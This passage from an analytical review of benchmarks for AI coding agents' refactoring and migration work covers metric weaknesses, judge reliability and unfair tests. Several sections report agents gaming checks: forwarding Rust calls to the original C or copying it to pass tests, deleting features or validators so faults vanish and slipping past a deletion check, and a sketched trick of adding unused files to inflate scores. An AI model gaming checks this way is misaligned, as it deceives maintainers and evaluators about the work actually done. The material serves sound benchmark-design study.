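Good evidence supports the claim about safety. In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) had an agent refactor 24,620 programming contest solutions in C++, Java and Python. The agent refactored each file twice, once using only its own judgement and once with a tool that listed code smells and scored the file from 1 to 10. Without the tool, it mostly renamed things. With the tool, it made more structural edits, and its test pass rate fell by 2.3 to 8.6 percentage points, depending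 on the language.

On badly structured files, the unguided agent was more likely to raise the score without breaking anything. The score above which the tool began to help ranged from 4.9 in C++ to 7.1 in Python. These thresholds are rough because the data includes few files with very low scores. When guided edits to poor files did pass the tests, they raised the score by much more than unguided edits did.

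Unrequested restructuring can also do damage. *Refactoring Runaway (2026)* found that agents asked to fix bugs often add unnecessary or unsafe refactorings. For example, an agent may add a parameter to a Java method that overrides a parent class's method. The new method no longer overrides the original because their signatures differ.

The claim that superficial edits are easy to review is weaker. In the experiment by Hagatulah and colleagues, unguided runs changed more lines than guided ones (a median of 139 against 103 in Java) because renaming a variable changes every line that uses it. A reviewer may read those lines quickly but could still miss a mistake in them. In CodeTaste, by contrast, agents that plan first tend to produce longer patches, so a superficial edit may be shorter or longer than the structural alternative.

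Agents also show little restraint in general. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models 60 small Java programs that the researchers considered already clean. A simulated user asked for further refactoring ten times without naming a target. The models left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns. On the 50 shortest programs, they rewrote between 8 and 31 times the original amount of code on average before first declining to edit. Recognised refactorings, including renames, made up at most about a fifth of the changes.

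The test was deliberately demanding, and a model that keeps editing because a user keeps asking is at least following the request. Still, the continued editing is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents make small edits out of caution, because a cautious agent would leave clean code alone.

The results from Jiang and colleagues give some support to the defense of modest edits. Most of the improvement in complexity and code smells came in the first turn. After that, the agents added code and the connections between classes increased. For code in decent condition, one modest pass may be the best response to a vague request. But the developer who split up Mockito's flat package didn't think it was in decent condition.

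### Caution or inability

An evaluator cannot tell from the finished patch whether an agent that only corrected typos considered a reorganisation and decided against it, did not think of one, or was unable to carry one out.

The instructed track tests whether the agent can carry out the work. On Mockito, GPT-5.2 passed this test, but Sonnet 4.5 failed because its version did not build. Making only small edits was therefore safer for Sonnet 4.5, whether or not that was why it did so.

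GPT-5.2's gain from planning is partial evidence about the other two explanations, because it shows that in direct mode the agent often did less than it could. On Mockito, a single plan wasn't enough, and GPT-5.2 proposed the reorganisation only when it had to produce five different ideas. It could therefore think of the larger change, but did not put it first. This fits an agent that goes for the most obvious fault. It also fits one that considers a large change too risky, because a plan the agent must later implement carries the same risk as direct editing.

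The experiment by Hagatulah and colleagues shows more directly that a model can do structural work it doesn't choose to do on its own. They used Qwen3-Coder, a small model from the same family as the weakest agent in CodeTaste. When it was given the smell reports, the share of its Java refactorings that extracted a new method rose from 6.4% to 45.2%. The number of extractions also roughly tripled, so the share didn't rise only because the model renamed less. Hagatulah and colleagues conclude that the ability was latent.

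That conclusion is reasonable for carrying out an extraction, but the tool identified the problems and their locations for the agent, so the result doesn't show that the model could have found them itself. The files were also self-contained, and dividing a function within one file is much easier than dividing a package. One of the three researchers works at CodeScene, which makes the tool.

The guided edits also had a recurring weakness. In Java, the agent split long functions into pieces and passed every value from one piece to the next, which raised the number of functions with too many arguments from 1,080 to 4,825. It was better at splitting code than at deciding which data and tasks belonged together. It also broke poorly structured files more often but was no more cautious with them, though its instructions were to continue as long as the tool reported code smells.

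A better test would keep the code and the request the same and vary the risk. Researchers could give an agent a thorough test suite in one run and a poor one in another, or tell it in only one of the runs that the maintainers would welcome a large reorganisation. A cautious agent should make deeper changes when the risk falls, while one that can't think of a reorganisation should keep correcting typos. Researchers could also ask the agent, before it edits anything, which larger changes it has considered and why it would not make them. Asking afterwards would be less useful, because a language model can supply a plausible reason for almost any patch.

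## Scores that rise without better structure

Some evaluations don't use a reference patch. They measure the code before and after the change and treat a better score as better code, so they don't penalize an agent for refactoring differently from one developer. But every measure leaves something out, and an agent can often make an *empty edit*, which improves the score without helping anyone who has to work on the code. Such an edit may be superficial, or it may move responsibilities around for no benefit.

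### Counting decisions

*Cyclomatic complexity* is the number of decisions in a function, such as `if` statements and loops, plus one. Suppose the online shop's order-handling function has 11 decisions, so its complexity is 12. An agent splits it into a caller with no decisions and three helpers with 4, 4 and 3 decisions. The four functions have complexities of 1, 5, 5 and 4.

| Version | Mean | Highest | Total |
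|---|---|---|---|
| Original function | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Caller and three helpers | 3.75 | 5 | 15 |
| Original function and three new ones that do nothing | 3.75 | 12 | 15 |

Splitting the function into four cuts mean cyclomatic complexity by more than two-thirds, but the total rises because each new function adds one. With D decisions spread over N functions, the mean is 1 + D/N, so an agent can bring it arbitrarily close to 1 by adding functions, even empty ones. Leaving the original function alone and adding three empty ones gives the same mean as splitting it into four.

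Reporting the highest complexity as well exposes the padding, but a good split and a bad one can still get the same scores. If the helpers check the stock, work out the price and take the payment, a programmer can read each of them separately. All three numbers could be the same if the agent instead cut the function at arbitrary points and passed a dozen variables from piece to piece. Scoring by the total rewards merging the four functions back into one long function, which lowers the total from 15 to 12.

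Other measures have similar weaknesses. *Coupling* is the number of connections between modules, and an agent can lower it by merging two classes that call each other, even if they do unrelated jobs. A count of overlong functions falls when an agent cuts each one to just below the limit. Counting several smells at once helps. When Hagatulah and colleagues gave an agent smell reports, the number of functions with too many arguments more than quadrupled, an increase that a count of long functions alone would not have shown.

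### Measures that disagree

Using several measures works best if real improvements to the code improve all the scores. Before language models could refactor code, researchers already had reason to doubt that this happens. In *search-based refactoring*, a program tries one refactoring after another, measures the code each time, and keeps the changes that improve the score.

In *Experimental Assessment of Software Metrics Using Automated Refactoring* (2012), Ó Cinnéide, Tratt and colleagues used this technique to test the measures themselves. They chose five published measures of *cohesion*, the extent to which the methods of a class work on the same data. Their tool picked refactorings at random in eight Java programs and kept any that improved at least one of the measures. Most of the available refactorings moved methods and fields between parent and child classes or rearranged the classes.

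The tool kept 3,453 refactorings, and after each one the researchers compared every pair of measures. In 45% of the comparisons, both measures changed in the same direction or neither changed. In 17%, only one changed. In the other 38%, one improved while the other got worse.

Two reasonable definitions can conflict. Suppose a class for orders has three methods, and a programmer moves a fourth, `print_invoice`, into it.

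| Method | Fields it uses |
|---|---|
| `item_total` | items |
| `item_count` | items |
| `shipping_label` | address |
| `print_invoice` | items, address, discount, currency |

Tight Class Cohesion, one of the five measures, is the share of method pairs that have a field in common. The move raises it from 33% (one pair in three) to 67% (four in six). Class Cohesion, another of the five, is the number of fields that both methods in a pair use divided by the number that either uses, averaged over all pairs. It falls from 33% to 29%, because `print_invoice` shares only one of its four fields with each of the other methods.

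The 38% probably overstates how often the measures conflict in general, because the tool discarded any change that improved none of the five measures. The discarded changes included those that made all five worse, where the measures did not conflict. However, an agent trying to raise a score will choose among the same kind of changes as the tool.

Changing a detail in how two measures are defined can also reverse the relationship between them. Ó Cinnéide and colleagues refactored a drawing program, JHotDraw, to improve one cohesion measure, LSCC, and found that Tight Class Cohesion mostly rose with it (correlation 0.8). When they used versions of both measures that count inherited methods and fields, and refactored to improve Tight Class Cohesion instead, the correlation was −0.8.

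The researchers also found that LSCC rose when the tool moved a field that hardly any method used up to a parent class that had no fields, an edit they consider harmful in practice. Tight Class Cohesion fell slightly, so a rule that no measure may get worse would have blocked the edit. But the same rule would also block moving `print_invoice` and many other changes that could be good.

Ó Cinnéide and colleagues conclude that a single, unifying measure of cohesion is impossible. I think that goes too far, because one of the five conflicting measures, or a future one, might still track good design. But the conflict does show that a benchmark's designers favor one view of cohesion over others when they choose a measure.

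### Measures against engineers' opinions

In *Search-based Refactoring*, Simons, Singer and White (2015) compared five measures, mostly of size and coupling, with 49 sets of ratings by working engineers. They commissioned ten class diagrams, five for a cash machine and five for a cruise-booking system. Each engineer saw one diagram and rated, on a seven-point scale, how understandable, reusable and flexible the design was.

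None of the 15 correlations was statistically significant. The strongest, between coupling and understandability, was −0.27, which is in the expected direction. This is limited evidence against the measures. With 49 responses, a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.28 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest one. Each engineer also rated only one design, so differences between strict and generous raters add noise. The engineers also judged finished diagrams, not the same code before and after a refactoring.

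The engineers' explanations are more informative than the correlations. In 22 responses about understandability, engineers said they needed more than the diagram, such as the requirements or how the program behaves at runtime. In 24 responses about reusability, they said the answer depends on the problem. Simons and colleagues conclude that a person may have to stay involved in the search for it to produce refactorings that engineers find helpful.

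Pantiuchina and colleagues (2018) found that standard metrics sometimes missed improvements that developers had reported in their commit messages. Developers can be wrong about their own work, but if the improvements were real, relying on these metrics would mean rejecting some good refactorings as well as rewarding empty ones.

### Shorter code as better code

The best case for scoring without a reference comes from duplicated code. If several programs solve the same sub-problem separately, moving the solution into a shared library makes the whole collection shorter. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in its benchmark, *MiniCode*. An agent gets a collection of programs, decides what a shared library should contain, writes it, and rewrites the programs to use it.

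Counting characters or tokens would reward code that is short but unreadable. Kovačič and colleagues give the example of Perl golf, a game of writing the shortest possible Perl program, which produces famously incomprehensible code. They instead use *minimum description length*, which measures how improbable the code is according to a language model.

```text
If every program passes at least as many tests as before:

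    cost = −log p(library)
           + sum over all programs of −log p(program | library)

Otherwise:

    cost = infinite
```

Here `p` is a probability from a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Ordinary-looking code is probable and gets a small penalty, while cryptic code is improbable and gets a larger penalty per token. The vertical bar means the library comes first in the model's input, so a call to a library function gets a small penalty if the function's name and purpose make the call easy to predict.

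Deleting code lowers the cost, but the test condition rejects the result if any program then passes fewer tests. An agent that does nothing passes the same tests as before, but the code's cost stays at 100% of the original, so the agent gains nothing.

*Librarian* searches directly for rewrites with a low cost. It groups similar programs in threes and asks OpenAI's o4-mini for eight rewrites of each group. It discards those that do worse on the tests and keeps the one with the lowest cost from the rest. The table compares it with coding agents on solutions to programming contest problems.

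| Method | Cost relative to the original | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Librarian | 53% | 90.7% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | 77% | 84.4% |
| Codex with o4-mini | 83% | 74.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 107% | 82.5% |

Librarian has an advantage here because it picks the best of eight attempts using the same measure that ranks it. The agents did much worse on whole repositories. In every collection that Kovačič and colleagues list, the agents' changes raised the cost to between 120% and 910% of the original. The 910% result passed all its tests, so it would have received full marks if scored on tests alone. These models are more than a year old, and current agents may do better.

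#### Does a low cost mean good code?

Kovačič and colleagues asked four co-authors to compare pairs of refactorings for 19 examples. All the refactorings passed their tests, and the pairs included the ones with the lowest and highest scores. Description length matched the judges' preferences better than token count or cyclomatic complexity did, though token count also matched them reasonably well. The judges didn't know the scores, but they had helped to develop the idea being tested, and their instructions told them to look above all for reusable functions. Pairs with very different scores are also easier to rank than pairs with similar scores. The result is encouraging but needs repeating with outside programmers.

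A separate experiment tested whether the libraries were useful for new problems. With the same selection step added to ReGAL, an earlier library-building method, a model solved 70% of new drawing problems, up from 49%, and 95% of problems about dates, up from 90%. This is better evidence than a preference, because the library helped with later work, but the problems were very simple.

The cost formula also seems to reward edits that don't improve the structure and that tests don't block. Suppose five programs contain the same routine, and each copy takes 1,000 bits. These figures are invented, but the pattern follows from the formula.

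| Version | Library | Five programs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No library | 0 | 5 × 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Routine in the library, programs call it | 1,000 | 5 × 20 | 1,100 |
| Routine in the library, programs keep their own copies | 1,000 | 5 × 50 | 1,250 |

The agent in the last row added a sixth copy and removed nothing. Its code still scores as much easier to predict, because language models are good at predicting text they have just read. Claude Code did something similar when it wrote a library, imported it into a program, and then wrote the same code again in the program instead of using the library.

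Counting tokens detects this trick, because six copies are longer than five, and so does counting calls to the library. Librarian does well on both checks. It reduced the token count to 66% of the original, and each library function had about five calls on average. Still, 38% of the functions were used only once, so they added a name and an extra place to look without removing any duplication within the collection.

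Compression also has little to do with many kinds of good structure. The shop's two folder layouts contain the same nine files, so their compression scores would be almost equal. When the developer of Mockito split its flat package into five, the classes probably needed more import lines, so the score may have got worse. MiniCode is therefore good for evaluating how well an agent removes duplication, but poor for deciding whether it has "improved internal organisation". Kovačič and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that compression may not correlate with reuse.

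### One occurrence is enough, and one leftover is too many

CodeTaste's static analysis rules look for particular constructions instead of measuring the code as a whole, but they also distort scores, because each rule records only whether its pattern appears anywhere in the repository. Suppose the task of updating the AWS tool's 178 test files had just two rules, an additive one for the new import and a reductive one for the old import.

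| Test files updated | New import appears | Old import gone | Rules satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No | 0% |
| 1 | Yes | No | 50% |
| 177 | Yes | No | 50% |
| 178 | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Updating one file earns as much as updating 177, and the last file is worth as much as the first.

Real tasks have dozens of rules with narrower patterns, so the score changes less abruptly. In the gqlgen task, for example, separate rules cover the old `interface{}` in variable declarations, function parameters and return types. With only the open request, Sonnet 4.5 edited about 193 files, and its few leftovers broke 6 of the 73 reductive rules, for a score of 93.3%. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.2 missed only three occurrences in the whole project and scored 96.7%, consistent with three failed rules out of 90. A few scattered leftovers lower the score almost as much as many leftovers of the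 same kinds.

The Bytebase task shows the opposite error, a score that is too high. With detailed instructions, Sonnet 4.5 changed 43 files, compared with the human developer's 51, but satisfied 100% of the rules. Thillen and colleagues call this score "inflated" and attribute it to the yes-or-no rules. The unfinished work must have been in places where no reductive rule applied, and an additive rule doesn't require the new construction to appear everywhere the human used it.

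An agent that knows what the refactoring should introduce could raise its score by adding one unused file with an example of each new construction. Additive rules make up 18 of the 81 rules in an average task, so the agent could score about 22%, roughly twice Qwen3's average alignment on the instructed track, without changing any working code. CodeTaste's precision measure wouldn't detect this, because nearly every line in the file would match a rule. There is no sign that agents did this. The reductive rules limit the possible gain, and a check for unused code would block this approach.

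Counting occurrences would make the score fairer to unfinished work. On the open AWS task, counting updated files would raise Sonnet 4.5's score from 15.6% to 81%. But a count would treat all occurrences as equally important, and sometimes they aren't. If the project can't drop the old package until the last import is gone, updating 177 of 178 files doesn't achieve the purpose.

### Keeping the old implementation

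An agent can also pass the tests by still relying on the old code. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 20 *migrations*, in which an agent moves a whole repository to another language, framework, platform or set of build tools. One task is to rewrite cmark, a C library that processes formatted text, in Rust. The program must behave exactly as before, so the original code passes every test, as in a refactoring.

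Hong and colleagues describe two kinds of submission that pass the tests without migrating the code. In one, the agent copies the C code into a new file and changes only the file's suffix. In the other, it writes a thin layer of Rust that forwards every call to the original C code. More tests of the same kind can't expose either, because the original code passes them all.

The benchmark therefore applies three checks:

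- **Migration audit.** A model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the old and new code and answers specific questions, such as whether the build still compiles any C. It answers each question three times and the majority counts. One failed question reduces the score to zero.
- **Behavioural tests.** The new program has to reproduce outputs recorded from the original. There are 130,118 of these checks across the 20 tasks, and one mismatch reduces the task's score to zero.
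- **Verification by agents.** Six coding agents get an hour each to find a difference that the fixed tests missed. They have to submit a test that the original passes and the new version fails.

A submission that passes the audit and the fixed tests gets 0.4 points, plus 0.1 for each of the six verifiers that finds nothing. Hong and colleagues accept a migration only if all six find nothing. They ran eight models at various effort settings, 520 runs in total.

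| Kind of migration | Runs | Passed the audit | Also passed all fixed tests | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build tools | 78 | 63 | 34 | 6 (7.7%) |
| Platform | 78 | 45 | 17 | 4 (5.1%) |
| Framework | 182 | 132 | 25 | 14 (7.7%) |
| Language | 182 | 100 | 12 | 4 (2.2%) |
| All | 520 | 340 | 88 | 28 (5.4%) |

The best configuration, Claude Opus 5 at its second-highest effort setting, had 5 of its 20 migrations accepted. Across all models, 118 runs passed every fixed test and would have received full marks from a benchmark that relied on those tests, but 30 of them failed the audit. The more common failure was to complete the migration but break some behaviour, which happened in 252 runs.

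#### When the old code is gone but its design remains

Hong and colleagues describe the 30 runs as preserving behaviour by skipping the migration, but this is too simple for at least five of them. All five were attempts at cmark that had removed the C code and replaced it with Rust. They failed only the question of whether Rust was really the implementation. In one of them, by Claude Opus 5, the judge found the same data structures in the same order, with the same manual handling of memory, and called it "the original transliterated into unsafe Rust". (Unsafe Rust is code in which the programmer turns off some of the language's protection against memory errors.)

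A run that copies C line by line into unsafe Rust does a lot of work, and the project no longer needs a C compiler. But people often move from C to Rust to prevent memory errors, and such a copy doesn't prevent them. Whether the run deserves a zero depends on why the owner wanted the migration. The audit can check objectively that no C remains, but deciding whether to give a zero requires a judgement about design.

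Two software engineering researchers assessed 156 runs using the judge's criteria and agreed with its decisions on 140. The judge was stricter in 14 of the 16 disagreements. On the cmark task, the researchers agreed with it on 25 of 26 runs. This shows that the judge applied the criteria much as a person would, though not that the criteria were right.

#### A perfect score or nothing

The fixed tests have the same drawback as a reductive rule. Of the 340 runs that passed the audit, 58% also passed at least 99% of the fixed tests, but only 26% passed all of them. Eighteen runs failed only one check. On one website, four models passed 21,768 of 21,769 checks. They failed the last one because the original home page changes its address to one ending in `/#/`, while theirs stayed at `/`. Hong and colleagues point out that this difference breaks existing bookmarks and links.

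This is a fair reason not to accept the migration as finished. But the migration then scores zero, the same as an untouched repository, even though a developer might need only minutes to correct the address. The benchmark also reports the average share of tests passed, which is more useful to someone who plans to finish the work by hand.

The verifiers found differences that the fixed tests had missed in 60 of the 88 submissions that had passed everything else. In one case, an extra space in a request header sent an upload to the wrong part of the program. The two verifiers that used Claude Opus 5 each found a difference in more than half of the submissions, compared with 22% to 26% for the other four. Without those two, 46 submissions would have been accepted instead of 28. The 5.4% acceptance rate therefore depends partly on the verifiers, and stronger ones would probably lower it.

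### Fixing a fault by deleting the feature

A checker that looks only for faults has the opposite weakness, because an agent can pass it by deleting the faulty code. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) measured how often agents do this. The experiment used 25 proposed changes to open-source projects, each adding a small feature with at least one planted fault. Many of the faults broke structural rules, for example by having a data module import code from the web pages. Three models, working alone, had five attempts at reviewing each change and fixing any problems in it.

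Wynter counted how often the fault was removed. A separate count excluded cases in which the agent deleted or emptied a file that the change had added, or undid a rename that was itself the feature.

| Model | Fault gone | Fault gone, feature files kept | Runs that removed the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 28% | 13 of 125 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72% | 47% | 31 of 125 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 80% | 45% | 44 of 125 |

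Fable is the best of the three by the first measure but slightly behind Sonnet by the second, because it removed the feature in more than a third of its runs. A project's existing tests are unlikely to catch the removal, since they were written before the feature existed. The agents had instructions to fix the problems, although a maintainer might sometimes be right to reject a badly designed feature. Fable also removed the feature in 5 of 25 runs on changes that had nothing wrong with them.

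The agents could also work with CodeAssure, a commercial checker that reports where a change breaks the project's rules. One of its checks reports when an agent removes a file that the change added. Haiku, Sonnet and Fable removed the feature in 19, 29 and 17 runs with this check off, and in 7, 2 and 0 runs with it on. The share of runs in which the fault disappeared hardly changed, so with the check on, the agents were mostly repairing code that they would otherwise have deleted.

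Wynter is affiliated with the company that makes CodeAssure, and that company has an interest in this result. The scoring program doesn't use the checker, and the outcome of every run is public, but the same team wrote both programs and nobody outside the team has audited the changes. This concern applies less to the deletions by agents working alone, because it is easy to confirm whether a file still exists.

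Agents also found a way past the deletion check. In 21 of the Python results that counted as repaired, the agent kept the file but deleted a *validator*, a piece of code that rejects invalid data. The validator imported code from a part of the program it wasn't supposed to use, so deleting it removed the forbidden import. The check missed the deletion because the file still existed and contained other code. Wynter found these cases by reading the changes, and proposes extending the check to functions and validators. A test that submits invalid data would be a stronger safeguard, because it would fail if the agent had deleted the validator but pass if the agent had moved it to a better place.

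## Tasks rewritten to have one answer

Many of these scoring problems arise because nobody has stated which structure they want. Some benchmark designers avoid this by specifying the result in full, naming the refactoring to perform, planting a flaw whose repair they already know, or asking for something measurable such as speed. This makes grading more reliable but leaves the agent with fewer decisions to make.

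### A description that matches the patch

*SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides full specifications for 170 tasks in seven programming languages. Like SWE Atlas, it started from real changes. Its 29,782 candidates were commits made after January 2025 that had "refactor" in the message and edited both tests and other files. It kept those with a working test environment, then discarded changes that were short, simple or confined to one file. In the remaining tasks, the human developer changed an average of 11.5 source files and 262 lines, far less than in CodeTaste.

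A commit message such as "refactor auth module" doesn't tell an agent what to do. Human experts, with help from language models, replaced each message with a description, about 685 tokens long, of which components should change, what they should become and which behaviour must stay the same. Shi and colleagues wanted each description to be *necessary and sufficient* for the human patch, so that every correct solution satisfies it and no unintended one does.

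Suppose the online shop's owner asks for three folders called `catalogue`, `basket` and `payment`. An agent that organises the files by layer now fails, which is fair because it ignored the request. But the layered layout is as good as it was before, so a layout can be good without matching the description. Somebody still had to choose between the two layouts, and in SWE-Bench ProMax the experts took that choice from the human patch.

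The tests also have to detect the refactoring, which is possible if it changes something they use, such as a function's name or arguments. In Betaflight, a program that controls small aircraft, the developer renamed fields such as `motorPwmProtocol`, whose name wrongly suggested that it applied to only one family of motor protocols. Tests that use the new names fail on the old code, and they are fair because the description given to the agent includes the renaming.

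Tests can also detect a commit because it changed what the program does. Shi and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label the tasks, and it labelled 43.5% as including new features, 41.2% as including bug fixes and only 66.5% as including refactoring clean-up. One task extends the scheduling charts in PlantUML, a diagram tool, from whole days to hours, which is a new feature by most definitions. An agent could reorganise the code correctly and still fail such a task because it got the feature wrong.

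### How often the tests are unfair

The experts also removed tests that required details the description didn't mention or checked behaviour outside the request. An audit described in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) had shown that such tests were common. From the benchmark's 500 bug-fixing tasks, OpenAI selected 138 that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one.

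The auditors found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks that were hard for o3. The tests were too narrow in 35.5% of these tasks and too broad in 18.8%, and the other faulty tasks had different problems. The total, often quoted as "nearly 60%", amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The audit didn't cover the 362 tasks outside this group.

In one task, from the Python code checker pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't in the description. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function crashes the tests. In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the developer fixed three bugs at once. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

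Unfair tests can also favor models that remember the original code. One task from the web framework Django requires a parameter called `edit_only`, although the description doesn't explicitly ask for it. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had perhaps added this parameter around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Naming the parameter in the description removes this advantage by giving every model the same information.

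Rewriting and review don't guarantee fair tests, however. SWE-Bench Pro also had rewritten descriptions and reviewed tests, and after its first audit OpenAI recommended the benchmark. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after engineers judged 249 of the 731 public tasks to be broken. A separate review, in which agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, found 200. According to OpenAI, tests from pull requests tend to be too strict because developers write them to check one particular change. SWE-Bench ProMax takes its tests from the same kind of source.

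Shi and colleagues give no error rate for their own review. If the tests in 30% of their tasks still rejected every good solution, the highest possible score would be 70%, and an agent that scored 41% would have solved 59% of the remaining tasks. The real error rate may be much lower, since experts checked every task, but an outside audit would make the scores easier to interpret.

### Half-finished refactorings

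Shi and colleagues tested six models in two harnesses: mini-swe-agent, which is deliberately minimal, and OpenHands, which offers more tools. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed every test.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.8% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.6% | 38.8% |
| GLM-5 | 22.9% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 20.6% | 36.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 26.5% | 32.9% |
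| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.5% | 19.4% |

With 170 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about seven points, so the order of the top few models in OpenHands is uncertain. The choice of harness made a larger difference: GPT-5.2 solved almost twice as many tasks in OpenHands as in mini-swe-agent, averaging 115 steps per task compared with 25. Newer models would probably do better in either. On SWE-Bench Pro, frontier models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, although the benchmark's broken tasks make it hard to tell how much of the gain came from skill.

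To find out why agents fail, Shi and colleagues compared the number of files changed by Sonnet 4.6, Kimi-K2.5 and the human developers. Nine in ten human patches changed up to about 20 files, compared with up to about 10 for the agents. The agents often edited the central files correctly but didn't update the code that called them, the configuration or the test data. Failed attempts also took more steps than successful ones, as agents made edits, saw tests fail and undid their work.

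File counts alone would be weak evidence of unfinished work, because a good solution can touch fewer files than the human one, and an agent that doesn't update the documentation also changes fewer files without failing a test. But Shi and colleagues also read some of the agents' logs, which support their explanation. Unlike a low score on an open task, this failure is hard to excuse as a difference in taste, because if half of the program still calls a function that no longer exists, the refactoring is broken whichever structure the owner prefers.

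### Naming the refactoring

A much shorter instruction can also specify what the agent has to do. *SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026) collected 1,099 refactorings that developers made in 18 Java projects. Each task gives a model one method, the surrounding code and the type of refactoring to apply. In 922 tasks, the model has to extract part of the method into a new one, move the method to another class, or *inline* it, which means replacing calls to the method with its contents. The other 177 combine two operations, such as extracting a method and moving it.

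A result counts as a success if it compiles, passes the project's tests and contains the named refactoring. An agent that does nothing passes the tests but fails the last condition. RefactoringMiner checks for the refactoring by comparing the *syntax trees* of the old and new code. A syntax tree represents code as nested grammatical parts, such as a call inside a loop inside a method.

| Model | Compiled and passed tests | Contained the named refactoring | Both |
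|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 554 | 674 | 457 (41.6%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 537 | 636 | 438 (39.9%) |

GPT-4o-mini produced 537 results that compiled and passed the tests, but 99 of them didn't contain the requested refactoring. Another 198 results contained it but didn't compile or failed a test. A benchmark that checked only for the refactoring, or only that the code compiled and passed the tests, would therefore have accepted many bad results. After Xu and colleagues added a second agent to review the code, some of the remaining failures were empty methods that had passed every test.

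These models are old and could not explore the repository. GPT-5.1-Codex, working as an agent on a sample of 200 tasks, succeeded on 82.6% of the single operations but only 13 of the 33 combined ones. When it failed, it usually did only part of the task or made a different change.

The combined tasks may be easier than this suggests. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 33 of the 142 tasks that required extracting and moving a method when it worked alone, and on 115 when a reviewer agent criticised its work. GPT-5.1-Codex is a far stronger model, so its low score is probably due more to departing from the exact combination requested than to being unable to write the code. For example, an agent that extracts a useful method but leaves it in the same class because other methods there need it has failed to follow the instruction, though a maintainer might prefer the result.

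The syntax-tree check also can't distinguish a good extraction from one that moves ten arbitrary lines out of a long function. The benchmark mostly avoids this problem by starting with methods that developers had chosen to refactor, but finding those methods is a large part of refactoring.

Xu and colleagues also left out tasks in which the developer moved a method into a newly created class, because a model could hardly guess that class. This keeps the tasks fair, but programmers usually have to create new classes when they break up one that has too many responsibilities.

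### Planting the flaw

Lin and colleagues build *SmellBench* by having a coding agent add code smells to clean code from seven well-known Python projects, including NumPy and pandas. The agent searches each project's longer files for places where a particular smell would fit naturally, and then introduces it. If the change breaks any tests, the agent has to fix them without removing the smell. Lin and colleagues discard cases that still fail.

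The result is a refactoring task with no features or bug fixes mixed in, and the original code is a known good answer. The 294 cases are divided evenly among seven types of smell, the seven projects, three levels of difficulty and the two settings. In one case, the *guided* prompt gives the file, `core.py`, and the smell, "feature envy", which means that a method depends too heavily on another class's data. The *targeted* prompt also gives the method, `parse_args` in the `Command` class.

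A model judge scored each repair from 0 to 10 on four qualities, including how completely it removed the smell. Lin and colleagues then rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1. They tested six models in two harnesses, and nine of the 12 combinations passed the tests on more than 80% of cases. But the highest average score for removing the smell was only 0.50, achieved by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the Qwen Code harness.

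A 5 out of 10 on the judge's scale means that the agent fixed only the most obvious part of the smell, so Sonnet 4.5's score doesn't mean it removed half of the smells. The high pass rates don't show that the smells were fixed either, because the smelly code also passes all of its tests.

Lin and colleagues also break the results down by setting and difficulty. The figures below appear to be for GPT-5-Mini in OpenHands, since their averages match its overall pass rate and localisation score. "Found" is the share of cases where the agent identified the right class or method, and "quality" is the judge's average score.

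| Difficulty | Guided: found | Guided: quality | Targeted: found | Targeted: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 67% | 0.47 | 92% | 0.58 |
| Medium | 65% | 0.50 | 92% | 0.57 |
| Hard | 67% | 0.37 | 80% | 0.34 |

Telling the agent where to look improved its repairs on the easy and medium cases but not on the hard ones. In the hard cases, the code smell spans more files, and code that looks like deliberate design obscures it. Finding the right method is therefore only part of the difficulty, although each figure covers just 49 cases, so small differences may be due to chance.

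The agents also edited too few files. They did worst on *shotgun surgery*, a smell that forces programmers to edit many scattered places to make one change. These cases involved 5.7 files on average, but Sonnet 4.5 edited only 2.7. Agents left work unfinished in much the same way in SWE-Bench ProMax. The 20-minute time limit, which many agents reached, may explain some of the missing edits here.

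#### A known answer is still only one answer

The judge gave the original code average scores of 0.96 to 0.99 on the four qualities, which shows that high scores are possible and that the judge recognises the known answer.

It doesn't show that the judge is fair to other good repairs. Before grading, a language model analyses the edit that introduced the smell, and the judge receives this analysis. The edit includes the original lines, so the judge can more easily recognise a repair that restores them. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's preferences may bias the scores. They could test for this by asking several programmers to repair the same smell in different ways and comparing the judge's scores.

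Data leakage is still possible in the benchmark, although Lin and colleagues say it is avoided because the cases are newly generated. Only the smelly code is new. The original code has been public for years in some of the most widely used Python projects, so a model that has memorized it could restore it without identifying what was wrong.

A planted smell is also unusual because one agent added it in one session. In an old project, poor structure builds up over years while other code comes to depend on it, and there may never have been a clean version. Dinu, Mihăescu and Rebedea (2026) created a separate benchmark, also called *SmellBench*, of architectural smells that arose naturally in real projects. Those smells are closer to what maintainers face, but they don't come with an original to restore, so an evaluator has to decide what a good repair would be, and sometimes whether the code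 needs one.

### Faster instead of better organised

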